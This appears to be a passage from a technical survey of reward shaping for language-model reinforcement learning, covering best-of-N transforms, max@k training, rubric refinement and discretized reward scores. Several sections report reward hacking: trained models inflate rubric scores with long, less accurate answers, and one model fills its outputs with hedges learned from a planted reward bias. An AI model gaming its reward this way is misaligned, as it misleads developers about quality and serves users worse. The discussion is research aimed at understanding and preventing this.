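A developer may also want to train a general model that will be used with best-of-N sampling. Ordinary training prepares the model to give one good answer, but the user will see only the best of several.

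Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that the best model for a given selection procedure is the solution to ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward. To find a practical transformation, they first replace each raw score with u, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. They estimate u from 100 sampled answers. They then apply

f(u) = e^(tu) if t is positive

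f(u) = −e^(tu) if t is negative

For best-of-N, t should be positive. In the paper's calculations and experiments, t = 5 suited best-of-2 and t = 10 suited best-of-4. With t = 10, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 8,100 times as much reward as moving one from the bottom to the 10th percentile.

For worst-of-N, where an attacker asks a chatbot for something harmful many times and uses the worst answer, t should be negative. For worst-of-4, t was set to −10, which gives the reward −e^(−10u). Improving the worst answers then counts about 8,100 times as much as improving the best ones by the same amount. High scores are discounted this heavily because the attacker will use the worst answer, whether or not the high scores contain errors. If the best answer were the one used, the same reward model's scores would need the opposite transformation.

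Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on a version of Google's PaLM 2. Its best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best alternative's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and its worst-of-4 win rates were up to 5% higher for harmlessness. A larger reward model scored the answers, and its scores match human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the gains for human users could differ.

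The best-of-N transformation is less extreme in raw scores than it looks. If the starting model's raw scores are normally distributed and t = 10, moving from one to two standard deviations above the mean adds about 13,000 points of reward, moving from two to three adds 4,200, and moving from three to four adds fewer than 300. An answer that scores higher than all 100 samples has a u of 1, so its reward can't rise further, however high its raw score. The reward is therefore convex across most of the starting model's range but flat beyond it, where a reward model's scores are often least reliable.

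### Training for the best of k attempts

When a search keeps only its best result, the goal is to maximize max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. For pass/fail rewards, this becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt passes.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, show that ordinary training can lower the chance that the best of many attempts succeeds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On a set of competition problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had nearly stopped producing some rare correct solutions.

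Training for max@k uses every set of k attempts from the group. Each attempt's new reward is proportional to the average of the highest reward in each set that contains it. With k = 2 and rewards of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, the averages are 0.56, 0.56 and 0.60. The second attempt loses its lead over the first because neither would be kept if the third were available.

Bagirov and colleagues extended this calculation to algorithms that reuse attempts from a slightly older version of the model. The table shows the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 attempts. The middle column gives the best result among four other methods that also train for best-of-N.

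| Benchmark | Starting model | Best other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.718 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.598 | 0.593 | 0.616 |
| LiveBench | 0.241 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.619 | 0.673 | 0.710 |

The new method improved on the starting model in all five tests, while none of the other methods did so on the first two. Its gain on CodeContests was under one point, though. On that benchmark, a single attempt by the new model passed 37.0% of tests on average, less than the 39.4% for the best of the other methods.

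Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain what max@k does to the reward scale. Under a KL penalty, the model that maximises max@k is also the optimum of ordinary training on a transformed reward with the slope

k × F(r)^(k−1)

Here F(r) is the share of that optimal model's attempts that score r or less. The slope never falls as r rises, so the transformation is convex. With k = 4, the slope is 0.5 at the median, 2.9 at the 90th percentile and 4 at the top. A developer who keeps the best of four attempts therefore has a mathematical reason to make high scores count for more, provided the scores are right.

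A pass/fail reward has only two values, so max@k can only change how much each problem counts. It multiplies the reward for a pass by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the pass rate at the optimum. With k = 4, this factor is 2.9 for a problem with a 10% pass rate and 0.004 for one with a 90% pass rate. Training concentrates on the harder problem because extra attempts will nearly always solve the easier one anyway.

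In tests on competition mathematics and programming, Matrenok and colleagues found that training with k above 1 usually improved single attempts less but did better when the model had many attempts. One of their versions needs only one new answer per prompt at each step, so it takes much less computation than comparing groups of k answers. It also needs a set of sampled answers from the starting model, but the developer can prepare these once and reuse them.

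Rare successes still make this kind of training difficult. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that learning the best strategy for k attempts can take about k times as much data as learning the best strategy for one. A small chance of a large reward matters a lot over many attempts, so the algorithm has to estimate that chance more precisely. The paper also shows that the best strategy can depend on earlier results. If a safe attempt succeeds, the next one can be riskier, but if it fails, it may be better to repeat it. This supports searches like TTT-Discover, in which later attempts build on earlier ones.

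### When the measurement contains errors

A convex transformation magnifies measurement errors as much as real improvements. An attempt whose score is 0.1 too high gets the same extra weight as one that is really 0.1 better. Even random errors that average zero can distort training, because the average of a convex reward rises as the errors become more spread out, whereas such errors leave the average of a linear reward unchanged.

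For the exponential objective, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the error X is independent of the true value V, then

log E[e^(β(V + X))] = log E[e^(βV)] + log E[e^(βX)]

The second term does no harm if the errors have the same spread for everything the model might write, because training then can't change it. If the model can make its measurements noisier, it can raise the second term without improving the first. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, dividing this term by β gives βσ²/2. With β at 20 and σ at 0.1, the noise counts as much as a real gain of 0.1. An adaptive β changes the size of this incentive but doesn't remove it.

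Noise also affects the final choice. If 25,600 kernels were equally fast and each timing had a random error of 1%, the kernel with the best timing would look about 4% faster than it was. A developer should measure the leading candidates again and choose between them using only the new measurements. The official leaderboard did something similar for the TriMul kernel. One more measurement may be too few, because the best kernel in the MI300X results changed from machine to machine.

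Exponential weights are safe when the developer will keep only one result and can establish how good it is with an exact or repeatable check that is hard to exploit. The Erdős problem meets these conditions almost perfectly, since a valid function proves its own bound. Kernel timing can meet them if the developer detects false speedups before they enter training. *HarnessTTT* adds a separate critic because its evaluators can have flaws that an agent could exploit.

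A learned reward model usually doesn't meet these conditions. Its errors can make even best-of-N harmful, and exponential weights would teach the language model to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates. InfAlign reduces this danger by limiting the scores of answers that beat every sample, but this can't help if a bad answer already ranks near the top. The developer should validate the reward model's top-ranked answers before giving their scores more weight.

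## Rubrics that tell excellent answers from good ones

A developer whose reward model ranks the best answers badly can try to fix the ranking instead of discounting high scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks one by one. They also prove a theorem about why errors among the highest scores do the most damage in training. The theorem can also be used to calculate how much a cap worsens the results when the high scores are right, and how wrong those scores must be before a cap is the better choice.

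### Why errors at the top matter most

At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, each answer's probability has grown in proportion to e^(S/β). Zhang and colleagues work out the consequences under two assumptions:

- The true reward V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across the starting model's answers. This holds if V is a percentile, so that an answer with V = 0.9 is better than 90% of the starting model's answers to that prompt. The average V after training is then also the win rate against the starting model.
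- The scores have the same uniform distribution. The reward model can put answers in the wrong order, but it can't bunch them together or spread them out.

Under the second assumption, the KL divergence depends only on β, so good and bad reward models move the language model equally far. The average true reward after training is

∫₀¹ v(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where v(u) is the true reward of an answer that scores u. The theorem assumes that all answers with the same score are equally good. If they aren't, v(u) becomes the posterior mean and the formula still holds.

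The exponential weights strongly favor high-scoring answers. When β is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers makes up 63% of what the trained model writes, while the lowest-scoring half makes up 0.7%. The table shows the formula's results for several kinds of error.

| Reward model | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) | Limit as β falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer in the right order | 0.900 | 0.980 | 1 |
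| Best 40% right, the rest reversed | 0.893 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Best 10% right, the rest reversed | 0.642 | 0.974 | 1 |
| Best 10% reversed, the rest right | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.90 |
| Worst 1% scored above all others, in random order | 0.815 | 0.596 | 0.005 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly. In the table, ranking the best 40% correctly is nearly enough even at β = 0.1. Ranking just the best 10% correctly is enough only after the model has moved further from its starting point.

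The reward model in the last row puts the best 99% of answers in perfect order, yet training on it ruins the language model because a few terrible answers score even higher. Reversing the order of the best tenth does far less harm, since the worst answer in that group is still at the 90th percentile. So a reward model has to keep bad answers out of the top scores as well as rank excellent answers correctly. Bad answers with high scores caused the collapses in the sigmoid experiments.

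The theorem can therefore be a reason for discounting as well as against it. If v(u) decreases near the top of the score range, the exponential weights are largest for the wrong answers, so flattening the scores there helps.

In real training, v(u) can also fall along the way, as the model learns tricks that raise scores without raising quality.

### What a cap costs

Suppose a developer has an accurate score and caps it at 0.8. As β falls towards 0, the model writes only answers that score 0.8. The best fifth of answers all have that score, so training doesn't change their relative frequencies. Their true rewards run evenly from 0.8 to 1, so the average true reward can't exceed 0.90. Each of these answers becomes five times as probable, so the KL divergence is log 5, or about 1.61.

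An uncapped score gives a higher average true reward at the same KL divergence. When β is small, the formula gives an average true reward of 1 − β and a KL divergence of log(1/β) − 1. Setting the divergence equal to log 5 gives β = 1/(5e), or 0.074, and an average of 0.926.

The same steps work for any high cap c. The capped run ends (1 − c)/2 short of a perfect score, and the uncapped run ends (1 − c)/e short, a shortfall about 26% smaller.

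Under light training the cap matters less. With β at 0.1, the capped run's average is

[∫₀^0.8 r e^(10r) dr + e⁸ ∫_0.8^1 r dr] / [∫₀^0.8 e^(10r) dr + 0.2 e⁸] = 745.2/894.2 = 0.833

The capped run's KL divergence is 0.87. The uncapped run reaches the same divergence with β at about 0.156 and averages 0.846. The cap does little harm here because the model still writes many answers below 0.8, where the two scores agree.

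The comparison changes if the reward model ranks the best fifth of answers badly. If it reverses their order, the answer with the highest score has a true reward of only 0.8, so the uncapped run's true reward approaches 0.80 as β falls to 0. The capped run's true reward still approaches 0.90, because all answers above the cap get the same score. The table compares the two runs at equal KL distances.

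| Order of the best fifth | Light training: uncapped | Light training: capped | KL of log 5: uncapped | KL of log 5: capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.926 | 0.900 |
| Random | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Reversed | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.900 |

Whether to cap the score depends on ρ, the slope of the posterior mean above the cap, which is the true reward gained per extra point of score. It is 1 if the order is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The uncapped score does better than the capped one when ρ is above about 0.17 under light training, or about 0.30 at a KL of log 5, so even a fairly poor ranking of the best answers is worth keeping.

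The break-even slope is above zero because, at the same KL distance, the capped run can move more probability into the best fifth of answers. The uncapped run uses some of that distance to favour some top answers over others. At a KL of log 5, all of the capped run's answers come from the best fifth, compared with 93% of the uncapped run's.

If KL distance doesn't matter and the developer trains to the limit, capping scores gives better answers than not capping them only if the very highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than all the answers above the cap.

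These losses look small because they are measured in percentiles. If the value of answers follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the median starting answer is worth 1.4 and a few are worth many times that. With a correct order and a KL of log 5, the capped run then produces answers worth 4.5 on average and the uncapped run 6.5, so the cap loses almost a third of the value. As with the experiments at Bing, the loss from treating the best results alike depends on how much better the very best ones are.

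### Refining a rubric

An answer that meets every criterion in an ordinary rubric gets the maximum score, so a better answer can't score higher without new criteria.

Zhang and colleagues first have GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each prompt, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks each answer against the rubric, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

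To refine the rubric, they collect strong answers from other models and score them with the current version. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to reflect differences in their quality. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. They then repeat the process with the new rubric, so each round focuses on the answers that are currently hardest to tell apart.

In one example, the prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds a criterion worth 2 points for saying that the patient urgently needs a scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer does. After this and other changes to the rubric, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

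The quality of the answers GPT-4.1 compares affects how it revises the rubric. Pairs from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more often led to basic corrections, such as penalties for obvious mistakes, while pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro more often led it to split a complex criterion into parts or require better evidence.

Strong answers are harder to use with an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preferences between answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used it to train a language model on medical prompts. The language model's win rate was 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the language model's own answers. A reward model trained only on another system's answers can learn features of that system's style, which a written criterion such as "recommends an urgent scan" leaves out.

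### Results of the refinement

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version already trained to reason and follow instructions. HealthBench and PRBench are separate tests that grade answers against criteria written by experts. In the table, "great" pairs come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" pairs from Flash-Lite. The last row draws on 16 leading models.

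| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating strong answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
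| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

Refinement with great pairs improved every measure. Refinement with one good pair raised the win rates by less, left the PRBench score unchanged and slightly lowered the HealthBench score. The benefit of diversity is less certain, because the gain from 38.7% to 39.7% could be chance. With 1,000 general test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

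Imitation is an important comparison because it also uses strong answers. It beat the initial rubrics on general and health prompts, so part of the gain from refinement on those prompts only closes the gap with imitation. The fully refined rubrics still beat imitation in all five columns.

Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer on the health and finance prompts. With the initial rubrics, or after refinement with a single pair, win rates and test scores peaked early and then fell quickly. After refinement with four diverse pairs, they stayed high for much longer and declined only late in training. Refinement seems to delay reward hacking without preventing it.

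To check the explanation, the researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Pairs from Qwen3-8B represented the high end of the scale, and pairs from the untrained base model represented the low end. Using four great pairs raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2% at the high end, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% at the low end. This fits the theorem, since agreement improved mostly at the high end, where errors matter most.

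The high-end figures are hard to interpret, however, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. If a fifth of the pairs tied, 49.2% would mean the rubric ranked 62% of the rest correctly. If none tied, the rubric would have done no better than a coin toss. So it is unclear whether the refined rubrics rank the best answers well enough to pass the break-even point. The rubrics from diverse pairs had slightly lower high-end agreement, 47.9%, even though they gave the best training results.

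### One model as author and judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge which answers won, so that disagreement between two models couldn't obscure the effect of better pairs. But this means we can't use the win rates to detect GPT-4.1's mistakes. If it wrongly treats a particular test as something a good medical answer should mention, the rubric rewards the mention and the judge may prefer it too.

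Their experiments show that such a win rate can mislead. When they added Gemini's answers to the ordinary reward model's training data, the health win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. They suspect the reward model had learned superficial features that a language model judge favors.

Refined rubrics did better on this check, raising the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351 as well as the win rate. The judge saw the prompt and the two answers but not the rubric, so it wasn't just counting the same criteria again. These are good reasons to think some of the improvement is real.

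Explicit criteria don't remove a judge's biases, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that language models favour their own answers even on criteria that a program can check. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The comparison here used GPT-4.1 to judge answers from Qwen models, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with judges from other model families.

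### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the idea that coarse criteria hide real differences between good answers. *RuACT* (2026) found that during medical training, all eight answers to a prompt passed the same criterion in about 36% of cases, so GRPO could learn nothing from that criterion. A separate judge still found quality differences in 71% of the cases it examined. Splitting such criteria into finer ones raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the finer criteria lowered it to 53.6%, so the gain didn't come merely from breaking ties.

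Refinement can also bring a rubric closer to expert opinion. In *Rubricon* (2026), a second round of refinement raised a measure of agreement with expert-written rubrics by 17.6% over the selected draft. This evidence is useful because people wrote the rubrics used for comparison.

The strongest criticism of rubrics is that they mostly reward answers for including things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with *Chasing the Tail*. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts with an accurate checker. Three leading models then judged the trained model against the starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

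The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

These rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), which also uses a model to write stricter criteria that separate a better answer from a worse one. So looking for differences between answers doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In the theorem's terms, long and partly false answers had reached the top of the scale, as in the last row of the first table.

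*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) casts doubt on HealthBench scores as independent evidence. Training on rubrics raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, a gain about as large as Zhang and colleagues got from refinement. But its score on separate physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

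The paper mainly blames the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Zhang and colleagues also use a weighted sum, though they acknowledge that it isn't the best method. Under a weighted sum, each criterion that refinement adds gives an answer another way to collect points.

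Another remedy is to penalise unnecessary content. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split each answer into sentences and measured the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. They combined this share with the usual rubric score in a weighted harmonic mean, so that a high value on one couldn't make up for a very low value on the other. The table shows their results on medical prompts, with win rates against the starting model.

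| Reward | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| A judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The criteria in the second row come from comparing the current model's answers with the starting model's. This method is the closest of the four to the one in *Chasing the Tail*, and it helped much less than measuring precision. But it doesn't test that paper's central idea, because the compared answers were not both excellent.

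Differences in the starting models may explain some of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model that won only 5% to 11% of comparisons, so it had much room to improve. The three critical studies started from models that already followed instructions well, so training could do more damage. None of the three repeated the refinement experiment with a judge that hadn't written the rubrics.

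A developer can check a new rubric as they would a reward model, by having judges rate its top-scoring answers. These judges should not have written the rubric or be able to see it. If their ratings rise with the rubric's score, capping the score would discard useful information. If the ratings stay flat as the score rises, as they would if differences among good answers were mostly noise, a cap loses little. If the ratings fall as the score rises, the developer should cap the score until they fix the rubric.

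The ratings need repeating during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a model trained on medical rubrics and graded its answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. The score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak, so a developer who stops training at the peak would gain little from doing this.

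## Rounding off score differences between good answers

Refining a rubric helps only if some good answers are better than others. For many prompts, several answers are equally good, so any difference between their scores is error. Giving them all the same score loses nothing and keeps a language model from learning the reward model's errors. This is the strongest argument for flattening differences between strong answers, but it holds only for some tasks. If the strong answers differ in value, equal scores give the language model no training signal to improve further.

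### Correct answers with very different scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The tournament has several events, so there are several correct answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won neither, gets −18.8. Training on these scores would strongly favour one correct answer over another, and slightly favour a wrong answer over a correct one.

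They propose two measures of a reward model, where ε is a tolerance below which a gap in score counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer gets a higher score: P(S_a > S_b + ε), given that V_a > V_b.
- Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get the same score: P(|S_a − S_b| ≤ ε), given that V_a = V_b.

With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 correctly ranks 10 of the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one wrong Wimbledon answer, so its discriminative ability is 83%. The researchers put its specificity at only 25%. Most public benchmarks don't detect this weakness because they are built on the assumption that each prompt has one best answer.

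Even a reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can have poor specificity. Suppose true value comes in whole-number levels, the score rises by one point per level, and the error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, which is too small to reverse the order of two levels. With a tolerance of ε points, specificity is only ε(2 − ε), or 19% when ε is 0.1. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and the average of the two never exceeds 83%. If there are only two levels, replacing the scores with pass or fail, using a threshold halfway between the levels, raises both measures to 100%.

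Rounding loses correct rankings when the errors are larger. Suppose the error is normally distributed and the two levels are two standard deviations apart. Raw scores rank the better answer first 92% of the time and the worse one first 8% of the time. With the halfway threshold, the better answer ranks first 71% of the time, the worse one 2.5%, and the two tie in the remaining 27%. Rounding removes most of the wrong rankings here, but also more than a fifth of the correct ones.

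### How the grouping works

A developer doesn't know where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which answers belong together:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's internal values on each pass.
2. The spread of the four scores gives an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about that answer.
3. For each pair of answers, a formula based on the normal distribution gives the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen gap, Δ.
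4. A clustering algorithm forms groups in which this probability is above a chosen minimum for every pair.
5. The groups get whole-number rewards in order of their average score, and all answers in a group get the same reward.

For Skywork V1, two scores can share a group if there is at least an 80% chance that they differ by less than Δ, which is 10 points. If two scores are 6 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, that chance is 92%, so they can share a group.

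If each standard deviation is 6 instead, the chance falls to 65% and the answers are not grouped. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the method less likely to group two answers, although developers would most want to ignore uncertain differences. The method mainly removes small gaps, which are often unreliable, and it may leave larger unreliable gaps in place. A rule that separated two answers only when one was very probably better would fit the purpose more closely.

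A concave curve, such as the sigmoid, shrinks score differences more at the top of the scale. It narrows the gap between two excellent answers even if the reward model separates them reliably, and it barely reduces errors between mediocre answers. Grouping scores treats a gap of 6 points the same way anywhere on the scale. Two excellent answers 20 points apart keep their order, while two poor ones 3 points apart can tie.

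But grouping discards the size of a lead. If three groups have average scores of 0, 15 and 90, they get consecutive rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3. An exceptional answer stays in first place, but its lead over the second group is no larger than the second group's lead over the third.

### Results with ties and a planted bias

Some RewardBench 2 prompts have several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues used these prompts to compare raw scores with two alternatives, grouping the scores and clipping the most extreme 20% of them. Each cell gives discriminative ability and then specificity, with a tolerance of 10% of the prompt's score spread.

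| Reward model | Raw scores | Clipped scores | Grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% / 42% | 99% / 44% | 97% / 53% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% / 45% | 98% / 43% | 96% / 50% |
| GRM | 97% / 41% | 93% / 34% | 83% / 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% / 35% | 93% / 33% | 85% / 56% |

Grouping raised specificity for all four reward models, while clipping raised it for only one. The downside of grouping looks modest in the table but larger on a stricter test that requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. With grouping, the share of prompts that passed fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM, because some wrong answers tied with correct ones.

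In another experiment, the researchers planted a bias in a reward model. Most of its training pairs taught it to prefer answers that followed the instructions. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When the hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, a language model trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Grouping limited the hedging and preserved most of the improvement.

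Clipping worked well when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data but failed badly at 20%. The researchers suggest that at 20% it removed the reward for correct answers instead of the reward for hedging. This is a reason to round off small score differences rather than clip extreme scores, at least when a bias affects scores across the whole range.

### Results with ordinary reward models

The most realistic experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models at two strengths of KL penalty. The benchmarks were IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. The table gives MATH scores averaged over three runs. The model scored 47.2% before training.

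| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The largest gains came with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores did the most damage. With Skywork V2, grouped scores gave lower averages than raw scores at both penalties. Much of the 33.4% is due to one failed run, in which the model answered example questions in the prompt instead of the real one. This fault also occurred with raw scores. With only three runs per setting, a loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

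These tests also suit the method, because an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong and an answer either follows an instruction or doesn't. Half the training prompts came from real chatbot conversations, but none of the tests measured how well the model answered such prompts after training. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding may slow learning and so lower a model's peak ability.

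### Why training needs scores that vary

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how similar scores slow learning. If all the outputs the model is likely to write get nearly the same score, none scores far from the average, so the model barely changes.

Their measure of this is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the model's own outputs to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

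(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Ranking every pair of answers correctly doesn't help, because correctly ranked answers can still have nearly equal scores. In an extreme case, a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a model faster than one that ranks them all correctly, provided it scores one good answer much higher than everything else.

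To test this, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the scores while keeping their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting model's answers correctly but had three to six times as much variance. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model.

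The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training with an ordinary reward model even worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could start to fall, so these models made early progress faster but didn't lead to a better final result.

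This experiment used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would enlarge small gaps within a group again but can't separate answers that tie exactly. Under GRPO, rounding can therefore remove a signal that only shrinking the scores would preserve.

### Useful and harmful variance

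Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when it comes from answers of unequal value. The total variance of the scores splits into two parts:

variance of S = variance between levels of V + average variance within a level

Ideal rounding would keep the part of a score difference that teaches the model to write better answers and remove the part that teaches it the reward model's arbitrary preferences.

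Score differences between equally good answers account for more of the variance as the model improves. With two levels one point apart and the same uniform error as before, they account for 25% of the variance when half of the answers are good, 64% when 95% are good, and 89% when 99% are good. On a task with only two levels, rounding therefore matters most late in training, when a group often contains no bad answers.

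Group standardisation makes this worse by enlarging small score gaps, even between equally good answers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to this effect, because reward models often give nearly identical scores to the images in a group.

Developers can reduce the problem without creating ties by leaving out the division. Small score differences then have small effects, and a real difference can still add up over many updates. A consistent bias can also add up, and this method doesn't remove it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried the method with a learned reward model on open-ended prompts, and both the quality and the variety of the answers improved.

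The experiments by Razin and colleagues give the reply some support. In the main experiment, the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with early gains in true reward, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. In a comparison of four public reward models, the scores from the model with the highest variance rose the most, but because that model was inaccurate, it did not produce the highest true reward.

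But the two papers' assumptions about true value are incompatible. Razin and colleagues treat ArmoRM's scores as the truth, so every difference between them counts as real. Viswanathan and colleagues find that ArmoRM has the lowest specificity of their four reward models, and they treat many such differences as error. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a small gap between two good answers is worth keeping.

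### Crowded top scores in translation

When a scale has too few levels, translations that differ in important ways can get the same score. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade translations on a fixed scale. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each translation separately, it gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the test set. Under GRPO, the model being trained learns nothing from a group in which every translation gets the maximum score.

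Many of the tied answers differed in quality. One test paired an expert's translation of difficult material, such as idioms and slang, with the best of four attempts by a weaker model. Gemini ranked the expert's translation first in 51% of pairs when it graded the two separately, but in 89% when it saw them together. It also gave fewer maximum scores when it graded translations together, between 22% and 40%.

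Yang and colleagues trained a reward model that compares a group of translations before scoring them. When the translations are similar, it looks for finer differences, which rounding would remove. During training, rewards from a model that graded translations separately soon approached the maximum, while rewards from the comparative model rose more slowly and continued to vary.

The comparative model also produced better translators, but crowded scores explain only part of the gap. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, the translator scored 74 before training, 84 after training with comparative grading, and 46 after training with separate grading. Much of the drop to 46 happened because the translator started writing English instead of Chinese. From Chinese into English, where English is the correct output, the score rose from 81 to 87 with comparative grading and to 84 with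 separate grading. The comparative model may also have ranked translations better for reasons other than having fewer ties.

### A few levels or a long upward range

Whether rounding does much harm depends on how true value varies among the good answers to a task. Viswanathan and colleagues assume a limited number of levels of value, with a best level, because people can perceive only so many differences. This is reasonable for naming a Wimbledon champion or solving an arithmetic problem. If the best fifth of answers to such a prompt are all correct, the loss from a cap calculated for rubrics disappears, because the answers above the cap are equally good.

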